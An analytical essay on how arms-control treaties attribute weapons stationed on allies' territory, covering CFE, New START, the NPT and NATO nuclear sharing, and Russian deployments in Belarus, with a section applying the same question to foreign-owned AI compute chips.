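# Counting rules for weapons stationed on allies' territory, and what they imply for foreign-owned AI chips

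## Why it matters whose account a stationed weapon is charged to

Arms control treaties restrict the weapons that states may hold, deploy or pass on to others, and many do so with numerical limits. A numerical limit needs a counting rule, which sets out which items count and against whose limit. When every state keeps its weapons at home, each weapon simply counts against its owner's limit. Negotiators face a choice when one state keeps weapons on an ally's soil, as the United States and the Soviet Union both did through most of the Cold War. A tank that belongs to one country's army but is stationed in another country could reasonably count against either country's limit, or both, and negotiators have at various times tried most of the possible answers. A similar question now arises for the computer chips that train and run AI systems, because firms from one country often keep them in another.

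### The terms

Counting rules can differ greatly from a plain count. New START, the US-Russian nuclear treaty of 2010, allowed each side 700 deployed missiles and bombers and 1,550 deployed warheads. As the Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2020) explains, the parties counted the actual warheads on their missiles but only one warhead for each bomber, however many bombs it could carry. The treaty on conventional forces in Europe (CFE), printed in the UK Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe* (1993), also has an article of "counting rules". It leaves out tanks still in the factory, tanks in historical collections, and tanks that cross the treaty area within seven days on their way elsewhere. These rules determine which items count. Attribution, which means assigning an item to one state's account, is a separate matter that treaties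 sometimes settle in a different article or hardly at all.

A stationed weapon could be charged to the owner state, whose forces possess it, or to the host state, on whose territory it sits. The CFE treaty's *Protocol on Inspection* calls them the "stationing State Party" and the "host State Party". It requires both to cooperate with inspectors but makes the stationing state fully responsible for its own equipment.

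Stationing means keeping weapons on another state's territory for more than a visit or a transit. Treaties draw that line in different places. The *South Pacific Nuclear Free Zone Treaty* (1985) defines stationing to include storage, stockpiling, installation, deployment, and transportation on land or inland waters, so a nuclear weapon on a moving lorry counts as stationed.

Control is the power to use an item or to release it for use. A tank's owner nearly always controls it, since the army that owns the tank also commands the crew. For nuclear weapons, ownership and control can be separate, at least in principle. One state may own a bomb stored in another state's bunker, and the power to release it may rest with the owner, the host, or both together.

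A counting rule can be based on any of these facts about a weapon. An owner rule counts a weapon against the state that owns it, wherever it is. A host rule counts it against the state where it is located, whoever owns it. A control rule counts it against the state that can decide on its use.

### Two hundred tanks

Suppose state A has 100 tanks at home and 40 in allied state B, and B has 60 tanks of its own. The total is 200 under either rule, but an owner rule counts 140 for A and 60 for B, while a host rule counts 100 for each.

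If a treaty limits each state to 120 tanks, the counting rule determines whether A complies, even though the armies are the same in both cases. Under the owner rule, A has to get rid of 20 tanks, while B can add 60. Under the host rule, both states comply and each can add 20.

A control rule gives the same result as the owner rule when each state commands its own tanks. But if B placed its 60 under a general from A who had full power to send them into battle, a control rule would charge all 200 to A.

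The rules differ even more in how the accounts respond when the states do something.

| | Owner rule (A / B) | Host rule (A / B) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting position | 140 / 60 | 100 / 100 |
| A brings its 40 tanks home | 140 / 60 | 140 / 60 |
| A gives B 20 of the 40 tanks | 120 / 80 | 100 / 100 |
| A moves the 40 tanks to a state outside the treaty | 140 / 60 | 100 / 60 |

The second row is a little perverse. B's neighbours might well welcome the departure of foreign tanks, but under a host rule the withdrawal puts A in breach, because the tanks land on A's account the moment they cross the border. In the third row A escapes from the owner rule with a change of paperwork. The 20 tanks can stay in the same sheds, and A now complies. So an owner rule needs some accompanying promise about transfers, or at least a limit on the recipient that is tight enough to make the transfer costly. (Here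 it is not: B ends up with 80 and is still far below 120.)

In the last row, the host rule no longer counts 40 tanks, because the state now hosting them never accepted a limit. An owner rule still counts them, but only if it applies worldwide. The CFE treaty covered Europe from the Atlantic to the Urals, so it did not count tanks beyond the Urals, whoever owned them.

Negotiators could also charge the 40 tanks to both states. A is then charged with 140 and B with 100, which makes 240 tanks when only 200 exist. That is a mistake if the negotiators want one accurate total, but it makes sense if they want two separate limits, one on what a state owns and another on what its territory holds. The OSCE's *Agreement on Adaptation of the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe* (1999) took this approach.

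Each party has a stake in which rule is chosen. Tulliu and Schmalberger (2003), in *Coming to Terms with Security*, a United Nations handbook of arms control terms, observe that states usually prefer to limit the arms in which others have the advantage. The same is probably true of counting rules. A, with a large force abroad, does better under a host rule, while a rival that keeps its whole army at home would prefer an owner rule, which charges all 140 to A. A negotiator's argument from principle about attribution therefore deserves some suspicion when it favours the negotiator's own side. Still, there are good reasons to prefer one rule to another, and they depend on what the limit is meant to achieve.

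### What the limit is for

A treaty may aim to cap a state's total strength, so that two rivals stay roughly level or neither can build up for a long war. Location matters little for that purpose, because A can ship its 40 tanks home or send them to a different front, and B has no say beyond asking them to leave. The owner rule fits such a treaty, since a host rule would understate A's strength by 40 tanks and charge B with a force it cannot command. New START's limits were of this kind, with the same numbers for each side.

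A different aim is to limit the forces that face a given border. Suppose a third state, C, borders B but not A. C's generals worry about the tanks across the border, and it matters little to them whether A or B owns them. The preamble of the CFE treaty, in the text published by the UK Foreign and Commonwealth Office, gives high priority to eliminating the capability for surprise attack and large-scale offensive action in Europe. A surprise attack depends on the forces already in place.

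The owner rule does a poor job of limiting how many tanks C faces in B. With a limit of 120 per owner, A could station all 120 of its tanks in B alongside B's own 120, and C would face 240 tanks without either country breaking the rule. A host rule with the same limit would cap the total in B at 120.

A host rule is still crude. A tank on the far side of B counts as much as one at C's border, and the tanks that A keeps at home don't count at all, though they may be only a short rail journey away. Negotiators can address the first problem by drawing zones smaller than a country. The second requires a limit on A as well as B, or on how fast A can reinforce.

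A nuclear treaty may also aim to limit how many states can use nuclear weapons, regardless of how many weapons each has. Alberque (2017), a history of the origins of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, quotes a 1965 US draft that would have forbidden any action increasing the number of states and organisations "having independent power to use nuclear weapons". President Lyndon Johnson gave a more exact definition in a letter to the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, in early 1966. He said proliferation occurs when a country without nuclear weapons gets a nuclear capability of its own, or gains the right or ability to fire such weapons without an "explicit concurrent decision" by a state that already has them.

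Johnson's test can be applied to the example with nuclear bombs in place of tanks. If A keeps 40 bombs in B and nobody can use them without A's consent, the number of nuclear states stays the same. If B can fire even one of them on its own, the number rises by one. An owner rule would miss that increase, because B can gain the power to use a bomb without owning it. A host rule would wrongly count every country with a locked bunker of American or Russian bombs as a nuclear power. Only a control rule tracks what the treaty is meant to prevent.

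Outsiders can hardly see who controls a weapon. Satellites can often find a tank, and markings or records can show who owns it. But whether B could fire a bomb alone depends on codes, guards, standing orders and what the people in the bunker would do in a war. A rule that counts weapons by who controls them may be right in theory and still leave the other parties relying on little more than the owner's word.

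A treaty can of course have several of these aims at once, in which case no single rule will serve all of them.

### Numbers and prohibitions

Most of the examples so far involve numerical limits. Tulliu and Schmalberger list quantitative restrictions as one form of arms control, alongside non-proliferation agreements, export controls and rules on the conduct of war. They class bans on whole categories of deployed weapons as disarmament. For attribution, a cruder division between treaties that set a number and treaties that only permit or forbid is more useful.

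The Non-Proliferation Treaty belongs to the second kind. *The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty's Gordian Knot* (Hood, 2026) describes the treaty's central idea as allowing only five states to possess nuclear weapons. Those five may not transfer the weapons, or control over them, to anyone else, and all the other parties may not receive, make or acquire them. The treaty sets no limit on how many weapons each of the five may have.

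A treaty like this prohibits acts, so strictly speaking it has no accounts. Lawyers ask whether a forbidden act took place and who committed it, and the answer depends on how words such as "transfer", "control" or "stationing" are defined. A single weapon is enough for a breach, whereas under a numerical limit one misattributed tank in 200 will rarely matter. One weapon can also put both the giver and the receiver in breach, without anyone having counted it twice. As with counting rules, the weapon belongs to one state and sits on another's territory, and the parties must decide which of those two facts has legal consequences.

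Some of the historical cases concern prohibitions and others concern numerical limits. The disputes over US nuclear weapons in NATO countries and Russian ones in Belarus are about prohibitions, and so are the treaties that create nuclear-weapon-free zones. The SALT agreements of the 1970s set numerical limits, as did the START treaty of 1991 and both versions of the CFE treaty. The INF treaty of 1987 is in between because it banned a whole class of missiles, but only for two states. That amounts to a limit of zero for those states, so it matters a great deal whose missile it is.

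START also contained a basing ban, which allowed weapons limited by the treaty to be based only on their owner's national territory. Where such a ban holds, the owner and host are always the same state, so no counting rule is needed to decide which of them a weapon counts against. The ban did not help with the nuclear weapons left in Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan when the Soviet Union broke up, because the parties had to work out who owned them.

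### The same question for AI chips

Compute is the computing power used to train and run AI systems. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), an analysis of ways to verify AI agreements, notes that a compute threshold can be either a total number of operations (FLOP) or a processing speed (FLOP per second). The total describes the size of a training run, while the speed describes what a chip can do.

Chips also differ greatly in speed, so a limit on them needs a common unit. The usual one is the H100-equivalent, the capacity of one H100, a data-centre chip from the US company Nvidia. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets it at 990 trillion operations per second in a 16-bit number format. A chip half as fast counts as half a unit. The paper's draft treaty would prohibit training runs of more than 10^24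 operations, a total that a thousand H100-equivalents at full speed would reach in about 12 days. It would also have governments register every cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents, so it combines a ban on an activity with an inventory of hardware.

Any agreement that limits or registers AI chips has to connect each chip with a country, which is harder than for a tank. A data centre with 10,000 H100-equivalents could involve four countries. A firm from one owns the chips, a company from a second operates them, the building stands in a third, and a customer in a fourth rents the machines over the internet to train a model. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) already separates some of these roles, proposing that large providers notify the US government of the big data centres they own and, separately, of the big computing jobs they run for others. Control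 would also be divided, because the customer chooses the computation, the operator can halt it, the owner can sell the chips, and the host government can cut off the electricity. If each of the four countries had a ceiling, the agreement would need a rule for deciding whose ceiling the 10,000 count against.

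## The Non-Proliferation Treaty and US nuclear weapons in NATO countries

By 1960 the United States kept thousands of nuclear weapons in Europe, including in countries that had none of their own. Diplomats who wanted a treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons therefore had to decide whether this already counted as proliferation. They settled, in effect, on the rule that a country does not become a nuclear power by having an ally's bomb on its soil, as long as the ally keeps control of it. The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 depends on that rule but does not state it, and governments have argued about the rule on and off ever since.

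### What Articles I and II forbid

Under Article I, each nuclear-weapon state promises not to transfer nuclear weapons, or control over them, to "any recipient whatsoever", whether "directly, or indirectly". It also promises not to assist, encourage or induce any non-nuclear-weapon state to make or acquire them. Under Article II, each non-nuclear-weapon state promises not to receive nuclear weapons or control over them, not to make or otherwise acquire them, and not to seek or receive help in making them.

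Article I bans the transfer of nuclear weapons and of control over them, so a state breaks it by handing over the power to use a bomb, even if the bomb stays in that state's own vault. "Any recipient whatsoever" covers an alliance or a jointly owned fleet as well as a single country, and "directly, or indirectly" rules out transfer through an intermediary. But the treaty doesn't define "transfer" or "control", and Articles I and II don't mention stationing, storage, training or joint planning. Most of the dispute over NATO comes from those gaps.

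### How nuclear sharing works

The first American atomic weapons reached Europe in September 1954, and in December 1957 NATO leaders agreed to stockpile warheads there. Alberque, who was an arms control official at NATO when he wrote his history of the treaty, describes the arrangement that followed. The host government consented to the weapons, and US forces kept custody of them. Only the US president could release them to NATO's Supreme Allied Commander Europe, who is always an American. Crews could fit a warhead to an aircraft or missile and arm it only after that release, and the weapon then came under NATO's control. Since 1946, US law has required complete American control of the weapons until they are released.

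The weapon is now the B61-12, a gravity bomb that fighter aircraft can carry. The United States keeps custody in peacetime, while crews from the host countries train to handle and use the bombs. According to Hood, NATO policy is that those crews can receive authority to use them in a conflict. Allies also contribute to policy through the Nuclear Planning Group, which includes every NATO member except France.

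Five countries host US nuclear bombs at six air bases: Belgium (Kleine Brogel), Germany (Büchel), Italy (Aviano and Ghedi), the Netherlands (Volkel) and Turkey (Incirlik). *The Legality of Nuclear-Weapons Sharing Arrangements Under International Law* (Colangelo, 2025) estimates that there were about 100 bombs as of 2024. It also estimates around 20 at each base, which would make 120, so these are round numbers. The number of US warheads abroad had fallen below 1,000 by 1993 and below 200 by 2011.

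Writers often call the arrangement "dual key". Colangelo's explanation of the term comes from the legal scholar Mika Hayashi, who treats the keys as a figure of speech. The United States always holds one key. The host holds the other, which gives it only a veto. It can refuse to let a bomb leave its territory even after the president has decided to use it, but it can't launch anything alone.

### The multilateral force and the Soviet drafts

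None of this satisfied West Germany, whose leaders wanted a greater say in nuclear decisions. Officials in both Washington and Moscow feared that West Germany might eventually build its own bomb. To address this, the United States proposed the multilateral force (MLF), a fleet of nuclear-armed ships with mixed-nationality crews, open to all NATO members and under the Supreme Allied Commander. It first raised the idea at NATO in December 1960 and settled on surface ships in 1963.

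Soviet diplomats worried about the voting rule as much as about the ships. In April 1963 Ambassador Anatoly Dobrynin told Secretary of State Dean Rusk that West Germany's first step would be to replace unanimity with majority decisions, and so remove the American veto. The objection was shrewd, because the European members of a fleet that started under a US veto could later gain the power to fire its weapons on their own, without any warheads being transferred.

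The draft treaty that Rusk showed Dobrynin that month would have allowed the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance, to create a multilateral force too. Dobrynin rejected any shared Warsaw Pact deterrent. The Polish leader, Władysław Gomułka, saw no advantage in one either, but he wanted the treaty to ban multilateral forces explicitly. When Nikita Khrushchev told his allies in October 1963 that he could accept NATO's existing arrangements if a treaty restrained West Germany, Gomułka tried to organise opposition.

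According to Alberque, Moscow never gave its allies a role in nuclear planning comparable to that of NATO members. But it did station nuclear weapons on their territory. Hood notes that by 1975 both superpowers were openly keeping nuclear weapons in non-nuclear countries, so a ban on stationing would have restricted the Soviet Union too.

The two sides put forward rival texts in 1965. The differences of wording look small, but each would have changed what NATO could do.

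| Text | What it would forbid | Existing NATO sharing | MLF |
|---|---|---|---|
| US draft, August 1965 | Transfer into the "national control" of a non-nuclear state, or any rise in the number of independent nuclear powers | Allowed | Left open |
| Soviet draft, September 1965 | Giving non-nuclear states a right to "participate in" ownership, control or use | In doubt | Forbidden |
| Soviet draft UN resolution, October 1965 | The same, with possession and "emplacement" added | In doubt | Forbidden |
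| Final text, 1968 | Transfer of weapons, or control over them, to any recipient, directly or indirectly | Not mentioned | Forbidden |

Spurgeon Keeny, on the staff of the US National Security Council, thought the Soviet phrase "participate in" would ban what NATO was already doing. In October 1965 he guessed that the Soviet Union might drop the phrase if the United States gave up the MLF.

Other countries wanted a much stricter treaty than either draft. In the Eighteen Nation Disarmament Committee in Geneva, where the formal negotiation took place, Burma called for "watertight" non-proliferation. India objected to a treaty that divided countries into nuclear states, non-nuclear states, and non-nuclear states with nuclear allies. The Latin American members proposed an explicit ban on the receipt, storage, installation and deployment of nuclear weapons. In November 1965 the UN General Assembly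 voted 93 to 0 for a resolution calling for a treaty without loopholes, and every side then quoted the resolution to support its own position. By April 1966 the committee was stuck, and it left Articles I and II to the two superpowers.

The United States and the Soviet Union reached roughly the bargain that Keeny had predicted. In late September 1966, a joint working group met in New York and drafted around the clock for several days. The Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, agreed that the treaty should deal only with what it prohibited, and only with warheads, not the aircraft and missiles that carry them. His negotiators dropped their language on participation, "access" to nuclear weapons, training, and the placement of weapons on allied territory. The Americans gave up the MLF and accepted a ban on transfers through a group of states. President Johnson reportedly thought there was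 "not one chance in a hundred" that Moscow would accept the result. The two governments agreed on the text by December.

Alberque presents this drafting as an effort to remove every ambiguity between the two governments, while Hood thinks the American negotiators looked for ambiguous words because the Soviet side would not openly approve NATO's practice. A US document from the time supports Hood's account. In April 1968 Under Secretary of State Nicholas Katzenbach wrote to the secretary of defence that the articles did not "explicitly" sanction NATO's deployments, since the Soviet Union had not been willing to endorse them. Both accounts could be partly right, because the negotiators could have understood each other in private and still chosen words that hid the understanding from everyone else.

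### The American answers of 1967

West Germany wanted to know exactly what the Soviet Union had accepted. In January 1967 William Foster, the chief US arms control official, went to Bonn and answered twelve detailed questions. By April the Americans had reduced these to four, with written answers for all the allies:

- The treaty covers bombs and warheads. A nuclear state may still transfer aircraft, missiles and other delivery systems.
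- Allies may consult and plan together on nuclear defence, so long as no transfer of weapons or control results.
- The treaty does not deal with US-owned and US-controlled weapons on allied territory, because these involve no transfer "unless and until a decision were made to go to war". At that point the treaty would no longer apply.
- A new federated European state could inherit the nuclear status of one of its members, provided that it controlled its own defence and external security policy. A looser multilateral body could not receive the weapons.

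Foster gave the document to his Soviet counterpart, Alexei Roshchin, on 28 April 1967. Roshchin made no comment, and later Soviet speeches in the Geneva committee did not challenge NATO's arrangements, as Washington had hoped. Rusk had told colleagues that they could hardly pretend to have a treaty if the two governments publicly contradicted each other on so important a point.

The treaty opened for signature on 1 July 1968. The rest of the world learned of the US interpretation only on 9 July, when the US government gave it to the Senate. Hood points out that 56 states had already signed by then, and that US records show the delay was deliberate.

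The result is a counting rule based on control, with only two possible answers. A bomb at Büchel is American because Germany cannot use it without the US president, and the same would be true of 2,000 bombs there. The rule does not limit how many weapons a host takes, how near they are to a rival's border or how well local crews are trained to drop them.

### The case for legality

NATO's legal defence has three premises:

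1. Stationing a weapon in another country is not a "transfer" if the owner keeps control.
2. The United States does keep control in peacetime, despite the joint planning, the training and the host's veto.
3. Once general war begins, the treaty no longer governs, so the president may then release bombs to allied crews.

If all three hold, NATO never breaches the treaty. If only the third fails, the bombs can lawfully stay where they are, but the plan for using them is unlawful. The two recent legal studies disagree. Colangelo concludes that the arrangements are legal, while Hood concludes that wartime transfer is illegal and that Articles I and II cannot settle the other questions.

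### Whether stationing is a transfer

Dictionaries don't help much. Both authors note that "to transfer" can mean to move something from one place to another or to hand over possession or control of it. Only the first meaning would rule out stationing. Critics can add that Article I mentions weapons and control separately, so transferring a weapon must mean something short of giving up control. Hood does not find this decisive, because the drafters may have wanted to cover both handing over a bomb together with control of it and handing over control alone.

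The words "to any recipient" seem to favour NATO, because there is no obvious recipient when the US Air Force moves a bomb from an American depot to an American-held vault in Belgium.

The drafting history also tends to support NATO's position. Poland wanted to ban physical transfer even where ownership and control did not change, and the Latin American text would have forbidden storage and deployment outright. Neither proposal made it into the treaty. India, which opposed stationing, complained that the final text made no attempt to deal with it, and in 1968 Mauritius listed the same omission among the treaty's weaknesses. Their statements are better evidence than those of NATO governments because these critics were conceding a point against their own interest. The Czechoslovak delegate, however, praised the articles for leaving no loopholes.

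States later disagreed about whether stationing complied with the treaty. The first Review Conference agreed in 1975 that all parties had faithfully observed Articles I and II, when American and Soviet weapons were already stationed in several non-nuclear countries. Yugoslavia recorded its dissent. In 1985 Sri Lanka said that stationing put both the supplying and the host country in breach, but in 1990 Venezuela saw no explicit prohibition in the treaty. At the 1995 conference the Philippines asked the Netherlands whether it was a nuclear-weapon state.

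Hood may be too cautious in calling the question unanswerable on the grounds that the negotiating states never reached a common understanding. The states that wanted a ban on stationing explicitly proposed one and did not get it, and some of them said so at the time. This is still the best-supported part of NATO's case.

### Who has control in peacetime

The objection concerns planning, training and the second key. One dictionary meaning of "control" is to exercise a restraining influence over something, and a host that can veto launches from its territory certainly does that. Colangelo, who defends the arrangements overall, admits that the veto looks like some degree of control. The usual reply is that the veto merely reflects the host's sovereignty over its territory. Colangelo calls this reply "rather anemic", because states can give up sovereign rights by treaty and often do.

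A better reply is that a veto can only prevent a launch. Johnson's test of proliferation was whether a country could fire without a nuclear power's consent, and a second key doesn't bring any country closer to doing so. If anything, a bomb that needs two governments' consent is less likely to go off than one that needs only Washington's.

But Johnson's test is not in the treaty. The American draft of 1965 included the phrases "national control" and "independent power", but both disappeared in the bargain that ended the MLF. The final text forbids the transfer of "control" without qualifying the word, so it could cover a partial share. Some non-NATO states probably read it that way. Hood infers this from their silence in 1967, since they had protested loudly against any allied role in nuclear decisions and would surely have done so again if they had thought the final text permitted one.

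On the narrower question of training, Foster said in Bonn that allies could train on delivery vehicles as long as the vehicles carried no real warheads. Such exercises transfer only skill, and Article II prohibits help with manufacturing nuclear weapons but doesn't prohibit training in how to use them.

Russia nevertheless made training and planning the centre of its complaint. According to Alberque, it first accused NATO of violating the treaty at a preparatory meeting in 2014, and it repeated the charge at the 2015 Review Conference. This reversed its earlier position, as Gromyko had told Rusk in 1966 that the treaty should not ban consultation. Russia has since reversed itself again, and since 2023 it has cited NATO's practice to justify its own weapons in Belarus. The Non-Aligned Movement, a large group of mostly developing countries, has been more consistent. In 2005 it called on nuclear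 states to refrain from nuclear sharing, and in 2022 it described the practice as a clear violation of both articles.

Federica Dall'Arche sets out the position of Italy, one of the host countries, in the European Leadership Network's *European and P5 perspectives on the 2026 NPT Review Conference* (2026). Italy argues that nuclear sharing reduced allies' incentive to build their own weapons, and that no NATO member has acquired an arsenal since the treaty came into force. The effect on incentives is plausible, given how seriously both superpowers took West Germany's nuclear ambitions, though US security guarantees might have had the same effect without any bombs in Germany. Italy also says that the controversy grew after Russia seized Crimea in 2014, and that the reasons were political because nothing had changed legally. That fits Russia's behaviour but not that of Sri Lanka, Peru or Tanzania,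 which raised the matter decades earlier.

### The wartime argument

In its 1967 answer, the United States said that deployments involve no transfer "unless and until" there is a decision to go to war. It thus apparently conceded that releasing a bomb to a Belgian crew would be a transfer, which is lawful only if the treaty has stopped applying by then.

Hood finds nothing in the treaty to support this. The articles have no exception for war. Article X allows a state to withdraw when "extraordinary events" threaten its supreme interests, but it must give three months' notice, which would be an odd requirement if the treaty lapsed automatically when fighting began. In 2011 the UN's International Law Commission adopted draft articles under which war does not automatically end or suspend treaties. These aren't binding, but they carry weight. In 1985 the parties agreed by consensus that observing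 Articles I and II was central to preventing proliferation "under any circumstances".

The American record of the 1966 talks supports NATO's position. Rusk and Gromyko agreed that the treaty would not deal with control of nuclear weapons during a general war, when "all bets are off". The record is good evidence of what those two governments thought, but little evidence of what other governments thought. Hood finds no discussion of wartime transfers in the Geneva committee after it received the joint text in August 1967, and a Swedish diplomat said in 1999 that his country had signed without knowing the American position. Colangelo quotes the sentence about wartime as part of the US interpretation but gives no separate argument for it.

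The trigger is also vague, because the 1966 conversation was about general war, while the 1967 answer refers to a decision to go to war, which could mean a much smaller war. It is unclear why a war in Europe would release the United States from a promise it made to Sweden or Mexico if those countries were not fighting.

NATO could drop this premise and argue that a pilot who flies only on the US president's order is more like a courier and never has control of the bomb. This argument would fit Johnson's test but would fit the treaty less well, because Article I also forbids transferring the weapon itself, and a Belgian pilot carrying a live bomb possesses it in any ordinary sense.

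The legal question matters even if nobody would consult lawyers in a nuclear war, because the alliance has to prepare in peacetime. Peru complained in 1985 that some nuclear states had declared that they intended to transfer control if war came. Hood's conclusion does not require anyone to remove the bombs, since a plan to breach a treaty later is not yet a breach, but it does make the peacetime rehearsals harder to defend.

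### What Soviet silence proves

Much of Colangelo's case depends on acquiescence, the principle that a state may be bound if it stays silent when it ought to object. The law of treaties also allows a term to have a "special meaning" if the parties intended it. Colangelo argues that the United States explained what it meant by "transfer" and "control", that the Soviet Union did not object, and that the views of these two states, as the main drafters, count for most.

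Some of the evidence is weaker than the essay suggests. Colangelo says the Soviets admitted they were not "enthusiastic" about some US interpretations, but the remark comes from Foster's account to the West Germans. One footnote describes Katzenbach's 1968 letter as correspondence between the Soviet and American governments, but it was an internal American letter, so it could not have obliged the Soviet Union to reply. The handover of 28 April 1967 is much stronger evidence, because Roshchin received the text. Katzenbach also wrote that Washington had warned Moscow of serious trouble if it publicly opposed the American reading, but added that the Soviet Union could not be expected to be bound by "unilateral interpretations".

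So there is a reasonable case against Russia and a much weaker one against the other parties. A treaty term has a special meaning only if the parties intended it, and the intention of two parties is not enough. Hood is right that an explanation published eight days after the signing ceremony cannot show what the first 56 signatories had in mind. But Alberque cites open discussion of the practice at the UN and in the press, including a *New York Times* article of November 1965 headed "We Are Already Sharing the Bomb". The treaty now has 191 parties, and those that joined after July 1968 could have read the American interpretation first.

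Hood's own solution relies on Article VI, which requires all parties to pursue nuclear disarmament in good faith. Hood argues that if NATO states had made steady progress since 1968, they would have ended nuclear sharing long ago. NATO could reply that the number of bombs has fallen from thousands to about 100. The remedy is also flawed, because flying the remaining bombs back to the United States would move them without destroying any.

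### The 2026 Review Conference

The parties discussed nuclear sharing again in New York from late April to 22 May 2026. An early revision of the draft outcome document, circulated on 13 May, noted "ongoing discussion" of longstanding and evolving sharing arrangements and encouraged dialogue on Articles I and II. According to the Arms Control Association's *Into the Final Week*, several NATO states opposed even this wording. They argued that sharing predates the treaty and complies with it, and some wanted the document to credit forward-based weapons with preventing proliferation. Non-nuclear states and China had pressed for the reference to sharing. TV360 Nigeria reported that Mexico rejected the idea of "friendly proliferation". The Non-Aligned Movement again called for an end to all sharing.

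Sethi and Samudra (2026) compared the successive drafts and found that the paragraph had shrunk by the third revision, which merely acknowledged "existing and evolving" arrangements. The president of the conference, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, cut the passage from the final draft. *The Anatomy of a Gridlock* (Elbahtimy, 2026) reports that delegates received that draft at midnight as the last day began.

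Even so, the conference failed, for the third time in a row. *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026), which draws on interviews with diplomats, reports that the main cause was a sentence about Iran's nuclear programme that the United States insisted on and Iran refused. The American delegate said his government had been ready to accept the final draft, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026). Viet never put the draft forward for adoption, so the parties decided nothing about nuclear sharing. The next Review Conference is in 2031. The deleted paragraph would not have settled the law anyway, because it only recorded that states disagree.

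### French forward deterrence

The "evolving" arrangements in the drafts included a French plan. Less than two months before the conference, President Emmanuel Macron announced "forward deterrence", which extended nuclear cooperation to eight European partners. By September 2026 Finland's entry had brought the number to ten, according to RTL's *Dissuasion nucléaire avancée* (2026). The plan involves new infrastructure, communications, early warning and intelligence links, according to The Jerusalem Post's *France works with European nations to increase strength as nuclear deterrent*. Höller (2026) reports in *Backed by France, Macron sees Germany as nuclear-deterrence ‘vanguard’ in Europe* that a nuclear-capable French Rafale fighter stayed temporarily at Nörvenich air base near Cologne in July.

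On the 1967 reading, the NPT does not cover delivery vehicles such as aircraft, so that visit raises no question under the treaty. If France went further and based warheads in Germany under French guard, it would have to argue, as the United States does, that stationing is not transfer. But if only French crews could fly the weapons, no ally would ever receive a bomb, so France would not need the wartime argument and its legal position would be stronger than NATO's. States that object to stationing itself would still object. Russia had already complained before the conference that France was widening the area of joint nuclear missions, according to *2026 NPT Review Conference* by MP-IDSA, an Indian defence institute.

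For now the French plan supplements American nuclear sharing. The Center for Security Studies' *Europe's Changing Nuclear Landscape* (2026) argues that the plan's success depends on NATO's existing nuclear arrangements continuing. The plan also does not create shared European authority to launch nuclear weapons. Under the American answers of 1967, a true European federation could inherit France's nuclear status. But if France gave a committee of ten governments the power to fire its weapons, it would be transferring control to a multilateral body, which the superpowers wrote Article I to prevent.

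## Russian nuclear weapons in Belarus since 2023

In 2023 President Vladimir Putin announced that Russia would keep nuclear weapons in Belarus and train Belarusian crews to use them. Russia had condemned this practice at the 2015 NPT Review Conference, but Putin defended the plan by citing NATO's own arrangements. Governments that defend keeping American bombs in Germany then had to explain what, if anything, was wrong with keeping Russian ones in Belarus, which borders Poland. The facts are much less clear than in NATO's case, because nobody outside the two governments has shown that the warheads arrived.

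### What the two governments announced

Russia withdrew the last Soviet nuclear weapons from Belarus in 1996, and the Belarusian constitution committed the country to becoming a neutral, nuclear-free state. The government removed that pledge through a referendum on 27 February 2022, three days after Russia invaded Ukraine. The new wording, which Colangelo quotes, says that Belarus "excludes military aggression from its territory against other states", although some of the Russian troops had invaded from Belarus.

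In June 2022 Putin offered to convert Belarusian Su-25 attack aircraft to carry nuclear bombs. Neither government publicly mentioned moving warheads then. On 25 March 2023 Putin said that Russia would deploy tactical nuclear weapons in Belarus, meaning shorter-range weapons for use on or near a battlefield. He added that ten Su-25s were ready and that Belarus had received launchers for the Iskander, a mobile ballistic missile that can carry a nuclear or conventional warhead. Training began in April. According to Colangelo, the certification course lasted two weeks, whereas NATO's can take months.

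The Russian and Belarusian defence ministers signed an agreement in Minsk on 25 May 2023 on storing the weapons at a special site in Belarus. The Russian minister, Sergei Shoigu, said Russia would keep control of them and decide on their use. On 16 June Putin said the first warheads had arrived and the rest would follow by the end of the year. The Belarusian president, Alexander Lukashenko, declared the deliveries complete in late December, and a year later said his country held "dozens" of warheads.

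The two countries then tied Belarus more closely to Russia's nuclear policy. *Russian nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026), an annual estimate from the Federation of American Scientists, describes the doctrine Russia published in 2024, which allows nuclear use if a conventional attack critically threatens the sovereignty or territory of Belarus. On 6 December 2024 the two presidents signed a treaty of mutual security guarantees, and Putin said that defending Belarus could involve the tactical weapons stationed there.

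He also promised the Oreshnik, a new intermediate-range missile that can carry up to six nuclear warheads. Lukashenko announced on 17 December 2025 that it had arrived the day before. In May 2026 the Russian and Belarusian armies practised moving nuclear weapons and deploying them from unplanned launch sites, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia and Belarus Launch Joint Nuclear Drills* (2026). That week Lukashenko joined Putin in presiding over a rehearsal of nuclear use for the first time. Daily Asian Age's *Why has Russia sent more nukes to Belarus?* (2026), a reprint from Al Jazeera, quotes him as saying "we have such weapons".

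### What outsiders have confirmed

The evidence for the launchers is good. Kristensen, who co-wrote the estimate, used a video of Belarusian Iskander crews in February 2023 to locate a training ground near the town of Asipovichy. *Russia Develops Infrastructure for Operational Use of Tactical Nuclear Weapons from Belarusian Territory* (Taranov, 2025) used satellite images to show that a base there, with room for 12 launchers, was nearly finished. The Su-25s probably fly from Lida, 40 kilometres from Lithuania, because Belarus's only Su-25 wing is based there.

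Researchers also found the Oreshnik site, partly from Lukashenko's remarks. Lewis (2025), in *Possible Oreshnik Deployment in Belarus*, explains that Lukashenko had mentioned thirty candidate sites. Since Belarus has only 15 former bases for the similar Soviet SS-20 missile, the search had to include disused airfields. Lukashenko also said that he wanted a place near Russia's Smolensk region and that the work had gone unusually fast. These hints led researchers to Krichev-6, an abandoned aerodrome five kilometres from the Russian border. Until August 2025 it apparently housed a small lumber mill. Builders then cleared the mill and completely rebuilt the railhead, a typical feature of Russian Strategic Rocket Forces bases. A video that the Russian defence ministry released on 30 December seems to confirm the location.

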